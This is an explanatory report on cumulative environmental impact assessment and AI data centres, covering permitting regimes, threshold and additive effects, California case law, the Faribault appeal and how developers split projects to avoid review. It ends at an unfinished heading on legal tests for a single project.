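# Lessons from cumulative environmental impact assessment for governing large AI infrastructure

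## Environmental impact assessment and the parts of an AI data centre

Environmental impact assessment is the procedure for studying the likely environmental effects of a proposed development, and publishing the findings, before a public body decides on it. The United States wrote it into law in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and most countries have since adopted some version. The procedure normally covers one proposal at a time, which suits a dam better than it suits AI data centres. Companies are building these large halls of computers by the hundred, often close together and on the same rivers and power grids. This raises the question of what can go wrong when public bodies approve them one by one.

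Suppose ten data centres each apply to take 3% of a river's flow in a dry summer. An official reviewing one application alone could reasonably call 3% minor. If all ten are approved, they take 30% of the flow, and no one has assessed that total. Assessors call this a cumulative effect, meaning the combined effect that a project and other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future activities have on one resource or community.

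### The steps of an assessment

Laws differ in detail, but most assessments follow the same stages. The first is screening, to establish whether a proposal needs an assessment. Some laws list the projects that always need one, such as power stations above a stated size, while others leave the decision to an official. A proposal that does not need an assessment may still need permits for its chimneys or wells, but nobody has to write a general account of its effects.

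Scoping then sets which effects, places and years the assessment will cover. For a data centre, officials decide at this stage whether the study ends at the site fence or includes the distant power station that will burn more gas to supply it. Next the assessors describe the baseline, the condition against which they will measure the project's effects, such as the river's flow in August or the sound level at the nearest bedroom window before the project is built. They then predict those effects, mostly by modelling. A dispersion model, for instance, uses an engine's emission rate, the height of its exhaust stack and several years of weather records to calculate pollutant concentrations at ground level around the site.

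The assessors must also judge whether an effect is significant, meaning large enough to require fuller study, mitigation or refusal. They can use legal limits where these exist, and otherwise rely on professional opinion about how much change a place can take. The developer may then promise mitigation, such as quieter fans or a cooling system that recirculates its water. In US federal practice, an agency may find that mitigation would leave no significant effect, and so skip the full environmental impact statement, the most demanding form of report. After public comment, the responsible body decides whether to approve the project, usually attaching conditions if it does. Where the law provides for follow-up, the project is monitored to check whether the predictions held and the operator kept the conditions.

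In the European Union and Canada, the developer produces the main report, generally through consultants, and a public authority reviews it. In the United States, the federal agency is responsible for the document, but consultants paid by the applicant often draft it, and amendments made in 2023 allow the applicant to prepare it under the agency's supervision. In all these systems, the developer supplies or pays for much of the evidence about its own project, and a public body decides whether to approve it.

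Under most of these laws, a finding of serious harm does not stop a project. The US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the 1969 Act guards against uninformed decisions but leaves agencies free to make unwise ones, so an agency that has honestly described the damage may still approve the project. One statute had to cover airports, forests and pipelines, and no single rule about acceptable harm would have suited them all. Legislators therefore left the hard limits to separate laws on air, water and endangered species, and relied on publicity and the threat of lawsuits to make officials consider environmental harm. California goes somewhat further by requiring its agencies to adopt feasible mitigation, though they may still approve a project with serious unavoidable effects if they explain in writing why its benefits outweigh them.

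### The main regimes

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to the actions of federal agencies, including the permits and money they give to private developers. A company that builds on private land and needs nothing from a federal agency is not covered. *Shifts in NEPA Affecting Data Center Development* (2025), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the White House council that oversaw the Act rescinded its implementing regulations, and that the Supreme Court issued its first major opinion on the Act in more than two decades. The firm expects a leaner process, with some risk of delay while opponents challenge the new rules. More than a dozen states have similar laws for state decisions, and those of California and New York also cover local zoning approvals. Texas has no such law, although developers are building a great deal there.

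The EU's directive, adopted in its present form in 2011 and amended in 2014, requires assessment for one list of projects and leaves member states to decide which projects on a second list need it. The first list includes power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more. Data centres are not named on either list in the 2014 text, so authorities often have to treat them as industrial or urban development. In Canada, federal law covers listed projects that affect matters under federal jurisdiction, such as fish, migratory birds and Indigenous peoples, and each province has its own law.

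In Alberta, a very large project can leave the environmental assessment process at the first step, when officials decide whether an assessment is needed. The province wants to lead North America in AI data centres, but its schedule of regulated activities does not include them. Assessment is compulsory for power plants of 100 megawatts or more only if they burn a fuel other than gas, which Alberta has in abundance. The Environmental Law Centre's *Early indications are that environmental assessments are not being required* reports that a provincial director found that neither the Wonder Valley project nor the Synapse project needed an assessment. The director had to consider several factors, including the presence of similar activities in the same area. It also reports that the federal agency excused two other Alberta data centres, reasoning that existing laws would deal with any harm they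 might cause within federal jurisdiction.

The Environmental Law Centre, a charity that campaigns for stronger environmental law, objects to these outcomes. The federal reasoning has some merit, since permits under other laws do bind the operator. But it holds only if those permits together cover everything that matters, which depends on how officials divide up a campus.

### What a campus consists of, and who permits it

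A large AI campus combines several kinds of infrastructure on one site. The Utah Legislature's guide to state and local approvals is titled *No single agency approves a data center*, and the same is true in most of the United States. The usual division of approvals is as follows, with many local exceptions.

| Part | Usual permitting body in the United States | Effects near the site | Effects elsewhere |
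|---|---|---|---|
| Computing halls | City or county, through zoning and building permits | Loss of farmland or habitat, runoff, traffic | Demand for electricity |
| Cooling and water supply | Local water utility; state water agency for wells, river intakes and discharges | Water use, steady noise | Less water downstream |
| Backup generators | State or local air agency | Exhaust, noise during tests | Some pollution downwind |
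| On-site power | State air agency, sometimes the state utility commission; federal bodies for nuclear and hydropower | Exhaust, noise | Greenhouse gases, gas wells and pipelines |
| Substations and transmission lines | Utility and grid operator for the connection; state utility commission for major lines | Land clearing | Emissions at the power stations that meet the new demand |

A developer sees all of this as one schedule. Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a trade group's chart, lists a load study by the utility and the regional grid operator alongside county plans for subdivision, noise, sewers and forest conservation. State and federal approvals for air emissions and wetlands follow, along with a certificate from the state utility commission if the project needs one. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs US legislators,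 certain types of generation may need permits from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Army Corps of Engineers, and a new gas pipeline connection may need FERC approval. Building on federal land generally requires the consent of the agency that manages it. States issue many of the remaining permits under authority that federal law delegates to them.

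The computing halls use most of a data centre's electricity. According to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), most older data centres drew one or two megawatts or less, whereas new requests for grid connection generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000. Power demand within the halls is also more concentrated than before. By 2027, a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak demand as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A facility's total load can also swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators are installing large batteries.

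Nearly all that electricity ends up as heat, which the cooling plant must remove. Some cooling systems evaporate water, while others use fans and chillers, which need less water but more electricity. The permit depends on where the water comes from. According to Minnesota Business First Stop, the state's guide for developers, Minnesota will analyse possible supply constraints for any project needing more than 100 million gallons (about 380 million litres) a year, but the developer's early submission stays non-public until formal review or permitting begins. If the data centre buys water from a town, control depends mainly on the town's own arrangements. Pennsylvania DEP, that state's environmental regulator, makes the local water utility responsible for updating its drought plan whenever a high-volume customer joins the system. A small centre in an existing commercial building with city water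 and sewers may need no state environmental permit, according to Oklahoma DEQ's *DEQ Information on Data Centers*.

Cooling equipment also makes noise around the clock. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in neighbourhoods near data centres, and residents describe a hum or a drone. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1974 guideline for avoiding annoyance outdoors is a day-night average of 55 decibels, calculated by adding 10 decibels to every sound between ten at night and seven in the morning. This adjustment raises the average for a constant source by about 6.4 decibels, so a steady hum of 49 decibels reaches the guideline. The evidence is thin, since most of it comes from measurements at individual sites and few of them use the day-night average.

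Backup generators usually burn diesel. They run only during tests and power cuts, so their yearly emissions are small, but they pollute heavily while running. Based on emission factors compiled by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, an uncontrolled diesel engine releases about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as gas-fired generation. Modern controls narrow that gap. According to IDEM, Indiana's environmental agency, the type of air permit a facility needs depends on its "potential to emit", along with its location and equipment. Potential to emit is the most the equipment could release within any enforceable limits on its use, regardless of what it actually releases. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources requires a construction permit only above set minimum emissions, so the need for a permit can depend on which engines count as one facility.

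By contrast, on-site power, meaning generation built at or beside a data centre to serve it directly, may run all year. US developers are turning to their own gas turbines and engines because grid connections are slow. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand it serves, so a 500-megawatt campus would need 650 to 850 megawatts. It expects perhaps 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, although only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. *Data Centers and Health*, a project of HEI Energy, an affiliate of the Health Effects Institute, is still examining neighbours' exposure to air pollution and noise from on-site power, and has been trying out a framework for cumulative exposures on a data centre in Pennsylvania.

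A campus that draws power from the grid causes most of its pollution at power stations elsewhere. The amount depends on which stations respond to the extra demand, and these are seldom typical of the grid. Wind, solar and nuclear plants generally run as much as they can already, so a new load tends to make gas or coal plants run harder. Analysts therefore distinguish the average emission factor, which is the mean for all electricity on the grid, from the marginal factor, which is the change in emissions when demand rises by one unit. On Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's figures, a megawatt-hour from gas releases about 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide at the power station and one from coal about 930. A campus drawing a steady 500 megawatts would add roughly 1.8 million tonnes a year if gas plants met the whole demand, and 4.1 million if coal plants did. Those plants already have permits, so if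 they can burn the extra fuel within existing limits, no environmental regulator has to make a new decision.

Grid operators do add up the demand from data centres, because an overloaded network fails quickly and visibly. The Environmental Law Centre reports that Alberta's operator found it could allocate at most 1,200 megawatts to data centres, gave all of it to two projects and put the other projects in a queue. A regulation of June 2026 then required the operator to prioritise large data centres that bring their own power. This eases the strain on the grid, but when the power comes from gas plants beside the data centre, it also brings their exhaust to the site.

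### The scale of demand

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres worldwide will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the present level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The figure comes from the agency's scenario for stated government policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The agency's April estimate was slightly lower, at 950 terawatt-hours, which would be around 3% of the world's electricity. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Their consumption grew 17% that year, and consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50%.

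The modest global figure of three per cent understates data centres' share of electricity use in the places that host them. In the United States they took about 4.4% of electricity in 2023, and the projections that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid collect run from 6.7% to 12% for 2028 and from 9% to 17% for 2030. These wide ranges matter because anyone writing an assessment has to say what else will draw on the same grid. New demand also comes from very large individual sites. According to Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the agency's November outlook covers 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of some 540 megawatts each.

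Kitson reports that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions should rise by 70% by 2030, more slowly than their electricity use, which implies somewhat lower emissions per unit of electricity. The power mix varies widely by region. The agency expects gas to supply around 60% of US data centres' electricity in 2030 and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, while renewables cover about 70% in the European Union. Estimates of current emissions differ. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite an estimate of 2.5% to 3.7% of global greenhouse gas emissions, but the agency's April report projects that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would put them well under 1% of the world total today. The lower figure seems safer because it is based on a direct projection of electricity use.

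Figures for water are older and rougher. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in 2024 that the country's data centres had directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them had consumed about twelve times as much. Alberta has issued a preliminary certificate to divert up to 24 billion litres a year for the industrial area where Wonder Valley would stand. That is more than a third of the US direct figure, though other users may share the water and some of it may return to the river. The municipality holds the certificate. The Environmental Law Centre wants data-centre developers to hold their own water licences so that the public can see how much each one takes.

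## What a cumulative effect is, and how well it has been assessed

Separate water licences would show how much each data centre takes from a river. Whether the river can spare the water depends on how much everyone else takes, so somebody has to add up all the withdrawals and compare the total with what the river can lose. US federal regulations called for this kind of analysis from 1978, Brazil followed in 1986, and Canada made it compulsory in federal assessments in 1995. Reviewers have mostly found the results disappointing.

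### What the term covers

The standard US definition of a cumulative effect dates from the 1978 regulations and covers past, present and reasonably foreseeable future activities. It included activities by anyone, so a federal agency had to count private factories and city roads as well as its own projects. "Reasonably foreseeable" ruled out speculation, though litigants have argued ever since about how wide the analysis must be. The regulations are no longer in force, but similar wording remains in California's law.

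A direct effect happens at the time and place of the project, like the exhaust from a data centre's generators during a test. An indirect effect is also caused by the project but comes later or farther away, like extra smoke from a distant power station or houses built along a new road. Both terms classify effects by how one project causes them. A cumulative effect is the combined effect of every cause acting on the same thing, such as a town's air. The same kilogram of nitrogen oxide can therefore be a direct effect of a generator and part of the cumulative effect on the town's air.

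Canadian assessors call the thing affected a valued ecosystem component, or valued component for short. Duinker and Greig (2006), in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, date the term to the early 1980s, when assessors had been spreading their effort so thinly over the whole environment that few parts of it got proper study. They give the example of a moose population in a forest open to logging. An assessor who studies only how logging changes the habitat cannot tell whether the population will last, because hunters are also killing the moose.

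Public authorities divide up such questions more finely than developers do. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook for federal agencies, cites a finding that more than 400 public bodies could make decisions affecting a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Each may decide its own question sensibly, and the delta can still decline. The handbook quotes William Odum, who called this "the tyranny of small decisions".

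### How effects combine

The simplest way for effects to accumulate is by addition. If farms, households and industrial cooling plants all pump from one aquifer, the aquifer loses the sum of what they each take. A single project can also have an additive effect over time, as when salt from a road through a national park lands on nearby plants every winter.

A synergistic effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. In the Council's example, one source discharges nutrients into a river and another discharges heated water. Together they cause an algal bloom, and the river loses more oxygen than the two discharges would have removed separately. This could matter for a data centre that returns warm water to a river already high in fertiliser from farms. The Council calls effects countervailing when they partly cancel each other out.

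A threshold effect appears only when the total stress passes a certain level. Duinker and Greig illustrate it with a stream in which fish come to no detectable harm as long as 30% of the flow remains during dry periods, so people can take up to 70%. Suppose one project would take 40% and another 35%. An assessor who looks at either project alone will correctly find that it does not hurt the fish, but together they take 75% and devastate the fish population.

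Let H(x) be the harm to the fish when people remove x% of the flow. Studied separately, the two projects do no harm, since H(40) = 0 and H(35) = 0. Together they remove 75% of the flow, and H(75) is severe. An assessor who adds up the separate findings of "no harm" will miss this, because the combined harm can only be found by adding the withdrawals first and then estimating how the fish respond to the total.

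The example also shows that a project with no significant effect of its own can still contribute to a significant cumulative effect. Duinker and Greig admit that it is attractive to assume otherwise and end the assessment there, but an assessor who did so would clear both projects on the stream. The assessor might still catch the problem if the first project were already running, because measurements would show only 60% of the flow remaining. The risk of missing it is greatest when the first project has been approved but has not yet started pumping, or when both applications are pending at once. Data centres in a building boom are often in one of these situations.

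Finding a threshold is much harder than using one. Duinker and Greig cite the collapse of the North Atlantic cod fishery as a case in which people pushed an ecosystem into a state from which it is difficult to recover. Few assessors of a single project have the time or money to discover where such a threshold lies, so they tend to assume that there is none, or that harm rises in a straight line. Sometimes they consult the public instead, which can work for a social question, such as how much traffic a village will tolerate, but not for a biological one, such as how much water a trout needs. Where science gives no firm threshold, the Council advises agencies to compare the total effect with a national, regional or local goal, such as an air-quality standard. Some harms may have no safe level, in which case only a legal limit is available.

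### Two tests for four data centres

Suppose an aquifer can supply 10 billion litres a year before its springs begin to fail. Farms and a town already pump 8 billion. Four data centres apply in turn for 0.6 billion each.

An official could judge each application by the newcomer's share of the total and call anything under, say, 10% insignificant. The official could instead ask whether the total exceeds what the aquifer can bear, which gives a different answer.

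| Data centre | Total pumped if approved (billion litres a year) | Newcomer's share of the total | Position against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.6 | 7.0% | 1.4 below |
| Second | 9.2 | 6.5% | 0.8 below |
| Third | 9.8 | 6.1% | 0.2 below |
| Fourth | 10.4 | 5.8% | 0.4 above |

All four pass the share test, and the data centre that breaks the limit passes most easily, because a newcomer's share shrinks as existing use grows. If existing users take E and the newcomer takes q, the newcomer's share is q/(E + q). A tenth data centre of the same size would bring the total to 14 billion litres and account for only 4.3% of it.

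The limit test shows that the fourth data centre would exceed the limit, but only if the official knows about the other three. Suppose all four apply in the same month, and four officials each add one project to today's pumping. Each official gets a total of 8.6 billion litres, finds it well under the limit and approves the project. The test therefore depends on a complete list of other projects, and much of the litigation over cumulative effects has been about that list.

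Neither test settles whether it would be fair to turn away only the fourth data centre. It uses no more water than the first, so its owner might reasonably object. The total would also fall to the limit of 10 billion litres if each of the four data centres cut its demand by 0.1 billion litres, or if the farms pumped 0.4 billion litres less.

### Why California's courts rejected the share test

The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990). The company GWF wanted to build a coal-fired cogeneration plant, which supplies both electricity and heat, in the San Joaquin Valley, where ozone already exceeded air quality standards. In the environmental impact report, consultants acknowledged that energy development across the valley could have a significant cumulative effect on ozone, but concluded that this plant's contribution would be insignificant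 because GWF's projects would add less than 1% to the area's emissions.

California's rules describe a cumulative impact as the change that results from a project's "incremental impact" when added to those of other projects. GWF read this to mean that the assessor should measure the increment, which in this case was small. The judges replied that the same rules cover projects that are individually minor but "collectively significant", so the analysis must address the combined effect. They also objected that under GWF's reasoning, which they called the "ratio" theory, the worse the air became, the less any new source of pollution would matter.

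The court also faulted the list of projects. The state's air regulator had recommended that the study cover the whole air basin, and the city had agreed, but the consultants covered only the middle of the valley, where they listed 30 energy projects. The state attorney general's office had pointed to about 116 cogeneration plants planned for the whole valley. Nobody could tell whether a wider study would have revealed a worse problem. The judges held this against the city because otherwise an agency could protect its report from challenge by leaving out the data that a challenger would need.

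The state revived the share test some years later in its own guidelines, which allowed an agency to disregard a contribution so small that conditions would be essentially the same with or without the project. In *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency* (2002), the court struck the provisions down because they would reduce the need for cumulative analysis as the cumulative problem got worse. It relied partly on an earlier dispute about traffic noise. The existing level was 72 decibels, already above the recommended maximum of 70, and the project would have added about 3 more. The project's assessors had called that insignificant, but an increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so the project would have added roughly as much as all the existing sources combined.

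The best argument for the other side had come from a legal treatise, which said that if any addition to an existing problem counts as significant, the need for a full study depends on what other people have done and hardly at all on the project itself. The 2002 court partly agreed, saying that one more molecule of pollution in dirty air is not automatically significant and that agencies must still judge whether a project's contribution is considerable. But they must do so in light of the existing damage, with a lower threshold where the damage is greater. This seems right in principle, though it gives officials no numerical threshold. In a badly polluted basin, a 1% contribution might be significant and a 0.01% contribution might not be, and the agency has to draw a line between them and defend it with evidence.

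### The method on paper

The Council's handbook, which was never binding, sets out eleven steps: four for scoping, three for describing the affected environment and four for working out the consequences. (Its summary mentions ten steps, but its table has eleven.)

Many academics use a shorter version with four stages. *Cumulative effects assessment under the World Heritage and Ramsar regimes* (Hamman, 2025) takes it from the Canadian researchers Gunn and Noble and applies it to the guidance issued under two conservation treaties. Hamman notes that no approach is universally accepted, but the shorter and longer versions fit together well. The table matches the two versions and applies both to the invented aquifer.

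| Stage | Steps in the 1997 handbook | The four data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 1. Identify the cumulative issues and set goals. 2. Set the area. 3. Set the time frame. 4. List other activities affecting the same resources. | Study the whole aquifer, however many counties lie above it. List the farms, the town and all four data centres. |
| Looking back | 5. Describe how the resource responds to change and what it can withstand. 6. Describe the stresses on it and the legal limits. 7. Define the baseline. | Use well and spring records to see how the aquifer behaved in past droughts. |
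| Looking forward | 8. Identify the links between cause and effect. | Model how far the water table falls as pumping rises. |
| Judging significance | 9. Determine the size and significance of the cumulative effects. | Compare 10.4 billion litres with the limit of 10. |
| Acting on the result | 10. Change the project or add alternatives. 11. Monitor and adapt. | Require cooling that uses less water, then keep measuring the wells. |

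Hamman's four stages end with judging whether the cumulative effect is significant. The Council's last two steps cover what the agency does in response, and the assessment has little practical value without them.

The hardest choices come early, when assessors set the study's boundaries. These need to be wide enough to capture the problem without making the study unmanageable. The Council advises following the natural limits of the resource, such as a watershed, and widening the area until the effects on that resource are no longer significant. The time frame may have to extend past the life of the project, because groundwater can stay polluted after the company that polluted it has closed. To limit the work, agencies should "count what counts" and leave out issues that would not affect the decision.

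If assessors use an aquifer's current, depleted state as the baseline, the comparison omits earlier losses. One of Hamman's guiding questions is whether assessors have used a past condition instead.

### A framework for people's health

These methods were developed for rivers, forests and wildlife. People living beside a data centre are also exposed to traffic, old industry and high electricity bills, and may already be in poor health. The Health Effects Institute's *Roadmap to Health* (2025) is an attempt to assess these factors together. An expert panel wrote it for the institute's energy programme, using oil and gas regions as its main examples. The US Environmental Protection Agency, the oil and gas industry and private foundations fund the programme.

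The roadmap has four phases: deciding who will take part and how, scoping the study, analysing the baseline and the cumulative impacts, and choosing measures to manage those impacts. Unlike most environmental assessments, it gives benefits such as jobs and tax revenue the same standing as harms. The panel did not intend the roadmap as a set of instructions. It wrote that existing assessments "fall short of addressing the totality of impacts in a truly cumulative way".

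Rosofsky (2026), in *A Framework for Assessing Cumulative Environmental and Public Health Effects*, used the Homer City Energy Campus in Pennsylvania to illustrate how the roadmap might apply to data centres. The outline lists ten groups to involve, from residents and local officials to grid operators and possible tenants. The team searched public hearings, news reports, permit applications and 13 peer-reviewed papers to find out which effects people cared about. It also mapped other data centres and industrial sites in the area. The data would come largely from existing public sources, including state air monitors, monthly water-use reports, traffic counts, electricity prices, household incomes and county figures on asthma and cancer.

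That makes the exercise affordable for a town or county, which matters a lot when permits are moving quickly. However, the time frame is one year before and one year after, which is long enough to detect noise, traffic and a rise in electricity bills, but far too short for cancer or the arrival of a second and third campus. County averages can also hide effects on the streets nearest the site. The outline gives a unit of measurement for noise, one of the most common complaints about data centres, but no source of data. Where no legal limit applies, participants and experts judge significance together. The work so far is an illustration, so it cannot show whether such an assessment would change a decision.

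### What reviewers have found

Agencies have often left cumulative effects out of their assessments. The Council's handbook reports a study by McCold and Holman of 89 short US federal assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies use these short assessments to decide whether a full environmental impact statement is necessary. At the time, federal agencies produced about 45,000 short assessments a year and only 450 full statements, so most small decisions received only the weaker review.

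Duinker and Greig's critique is the best known. They were so discouraged by Canadian practice that they thought it was doing more damage than good, because it let people believe that somebody was looking after the rivers and the wildlife. They describe six problems:

1. The law attaches the cumulative study to individual projects, where it fits badly.
2. Developers and regulators concentrate on getting the project approved.
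3. Nobody knows where most ecological thresholds lie.
4. Assessors do the ordinary study first and then put cumulative effects in a separate chapter at the end.
5. Practitioners have a weak grasp of what cumulative effects are.
6. Assessors treat future development too narrowly, looking a few years ahead at a small range of activities and a single "most likely" scenario.

Duinker and Greig acknowledge that they based this list of faults on their career experience, not on a formal review of documents, and they give few examples. The list is therefore an expert diagnosis and cannot show how common each fault was. They do cite one systematic study, in which Baxter, Ross and Spaling reviewed 12 Canadian cumulative assessments in 2001 and found inadequate scoping, weak analysis and weak follow-up. The sample is small, but the findings are consistent with the list.

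The two accounts disagree less than they appear to about how cumulative analysis should relate to ordinary project assessment. Baxter and colleagues complained that assessors did not distinguish the two enough, having found them using project-sized methods on a problem that was larger than the project. Duinker and Greig complained that assessors separated the two. They wanted the larger view to govern the whole assessment, because fish in a river respond to the intake pipe, the warm outflow, the pollution from upstream and the anglers all at once.

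British experience suggests that money and a clear legal duty are not enough to produce useful cumulative assessments. UK law requires cumulative assessment for several kinds of project. *Same Space, Different Standards*, a review of assessments for marine mammals, cites Cooper and Sheate's 2002 study of UK environmental statements to support the view that the cumulative part could be the most meaningful component of an assessment. *Obligations and aspirations* examined the statements for the world's largest offshore wind farms, all of them in UK waters. These are expensive projects with capable developers, but the reviewers found that the cumulative assessments did not give decision-makers the information they needed to manage the effects.

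The problem persisted as research accumulated. *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Blakley and Russell, 2019) reviewed 171 academic papers published between 2008 and 2018. The most common complaint was that people use the term without defining it properly. German consultants, for example, had no shared understanding of what "cumulative" and "synergistic" meant. Authors in several countries also wanted more specific guidance from governments. The review covered only papers in English, 60% of them from North America, and Blakley and Russell point out that good practical work is often not published in academic journals. The review may therefore make the field look somewhat worse than it is.

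Olagunju, Appiah and colleagues, in *Cumulative effects assessment requirements in selected developed and developing countries*, compared law and practice in eight countries, chosen because each had legal requirements or some evidence of progress. They call Canadian practice "at best deficient, and at worst entirely absent". Australia has better rules for large coal mines and for coal seam gas, which companies extract by pumping water out of coal beds. After public alarm about coal seam gas, the national parliament amended the law in 2013. Assessors must now consider a project's effect on water together with that of other developments, and an independent scientific committee reviews the developer's work before the minister decides. Gaps in groundwater data remain, and the assessments still tend to be vague about how far into the future they extend.

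The evidence is uneven, and some of it is old. The reviews of actual assessments also graded documents, and a good document does not guarantee a good environmental outcome. But the same faults recur across countries, industries and decades, in studies that used different methods. Assessments of data centres would probably repeat them without a deliberate effort to avoid them.

### The developer's incentives, and what project studies can still do

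A developer that pays for an assessment usually wants its project approved. If it spent another six months studying its neighbours' water use, it would bear the whole cost of the delay, most of the benefit would go to other users of the river, and the extra work might supply evidence for refusing the project. Duinker and Greig think that many developers care about the environment, but that companies with tight margins generally do what they must to get a favourable decision, and that cumulative effects are an easy place to save effort.

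Developers can also fairly complain that a company can redesign only its own cooling system, and may have no way to learn what its competitors plan. For the Cheviot coal mine in Alberta, the assessors could not obtain other companies' plans and were unwilling to invent them. Blakley and Russell found the same difficulty in wind power. Data-centre developers also keep their plans secret, which confidentiality rules such as Minnesota's make easier.

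The public body dealing with the developer may not correct the bias. Rosofsky's outline for Homer City lists tax benefits, jobs and new infrastructure as the likely interests of local government. If a city council hopes for the revenue and also decides how much study the project needs, neither the council nor the developer has a strong reason to ask for more. Olagunju and colleagues conclude that governments should rely much less on developers and take responsibility for cumulative assessment themselves. Australia's scientific committee is a more modest remedy, since the developer still writes the study but is no longer the final judge of its quality.

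Duinker and Greig would rather have governments assess whole regions, but they concede that scrapping project-level studies is impractical, because the law requires them and few places have a regional plan to replace them. For many communities, the developer's study is the only one anyone will do, so it makes sense to improve it. Several of the improvements they suggest are cheap. Regulators could require developers to share their plans. Assessors could analyze several scenarios of future building instead of guessing which is most likely, and could state the threshold they have assumed so that others can challenge it. In 1997, the Council similarly advised agencies not to let missing research stop them from doing the analysis they could already do.

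This reply is strong for data centres where effects simply add up. Water agencies keep registers of licences and grid operators keep queues of connection requests, so an assessor can often put together a rough total within weeks. The queues include projects that nobody will build, which is a reason to use scenarios rather than leave the total out. The Hanford court similarly noted that the valley's air pollution districts already held much of the information missing from the report. Project studies will remain weak where the threshold is unknown or the effects interact, because no single developer will fund ten years of research on a river.

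### Faribault

A recent case from Minnesota shows how little an assessment can contain. Archer Datacenters plans to build up to 500,000 square feet of data centres on an 84-acre site it owns in Faribault, according to MPR News' *Appeals court rules against Faribault* (2026). In August 2025 the city council approved an environmental assessment worksheet, a short document that local governments in Minnesota use to decide whether to require a full environmental impact statement. The council decided not to require one.

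The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy took the City of Faribault to court. In its *Initial Brief of Relator* (2025), the group argued, among other things, that the analysis of cumulative effects was legally flawed and unsupported by the evidence. It said the city had ignored other data centres and industries drawing on the same water and energy. The city replied in its own brief that its finding was reasonable.

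The Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled against the city on June 8, 2026. According to Bench & Bar of Minnesota (2026), the state bar association's magazine, the judges found too little evidence on air quality and noise, and no adequate explanation of why the project's greenhouse gas emissions would be insignificant. They also said the city could not leave further environmental analysis to a later permitting stage. The city had concluded that there would be no cumulative effects, but the court found nothing in the record to show that it had considered any, and was "left to guess" how the city had reached its conclusion.

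In an earlier, related Minnesota case, a 1999 opinion by Judge Huspeni on a pig-farming project with several connected sites held that an agency should consider the sites' cumulative effects when deciding whether the project could do significant harm. Huspeni also wrote that an agency would be acting arbitrarily if it recognised a potential for harm, admitted that it could reasonably obtain the missing information, and still declined to require a full statement.

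Under the Faribault ruling, the city must either require a full environmental impact statement or postpone its decision until it has the missing information. The court did not find that the data centre would strain the city's water or power supply, or that its effects together with those of other users would be serious. The city may still be able to approve the project without a full statement if it lists the other large users, adds up their demand and gives evidence that the total is tolerable. In CBS News' *Development of data center in Faribault slowed by Minnesota Court of Appeals*, Archer accepts that the city needs more definite information but says it does not believe that a full statement will be warranted.

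## What counts as one project: how developments are split to avoid review

In Faribault the city at least looked at one data centre on one site. A developer can also divide a campus into parts, so that officials review each part separately or not at all. Lawyers call this project splitting, segmentation, piecemealing or salami slicing. Nobody assesses the combined impact, much as with the four data centres on the aquifer, but those had separate owners, and perhaps none of them knew the total. When one developer splits one campus, somebody has known the total from the start, and regulators need a legal way to make that person disclose it.

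### The forms of splitting

The simplest form of splitting keeps each part of a project below the size threshold for assessment. Suppose a country requires an assessment for any data centre of 100 megawatts or more, and a developer wants to build a 360-megawatt campus. The developer files four applications, each for a 90-megawatt phase. An official checks each application separately and correctly finds that it falls below the threshold, so the whole campus is built without an assessment.

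Lowering the size limit that triggers review does little to prevent splitting. If the limit falls to 50 megawatts, a developer planning 360 megawatts can file eight applications of 45. A project of C megawatts must be split into more than C/L parts to stay under a limit of L, so halving the limit roughly doubles the developer's paperwork. It also brings into review many small projects that are not part of a larger one.

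A counting rule works better. Officials could add up everything the same developer has built or applied for nearby in, say, the past five years. The first 90 megawatts would still avoid assessment, but the second application would bring the total to 180 and require one. By then the first phase may be running, and the assessor may treat it as part of the existing surroundings.

Other forms of splitting work even where there is no size limit.

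| Form | How it works on an AI campus | Why the total disappears |
|---|---|---|
| By phase | The developer applies for the first hall now and for the others once it is running | Later halls count as future plans |
| By component | The halls, substation, gas engines and water main go forward as separate projects | Each study stops at its own component |
| By owner | Different companies hold the land, the halls and the power plant | No single applicant is responsible for the whole |
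| By permit | One company proposes the whole campus, but officials decide each permit under its own narrow rule | No single permit raises the campus's effects |

Many of these arrangements have innocent explanations. Lenders finance power plants and data halls on different terms, utilities often insist on owning the substation, and few companies can pay for four phases at once. A developer's motives are also hard to prove. Courts have therefore mostly asked how the parts depend on one another.

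### Legal tests for a single project

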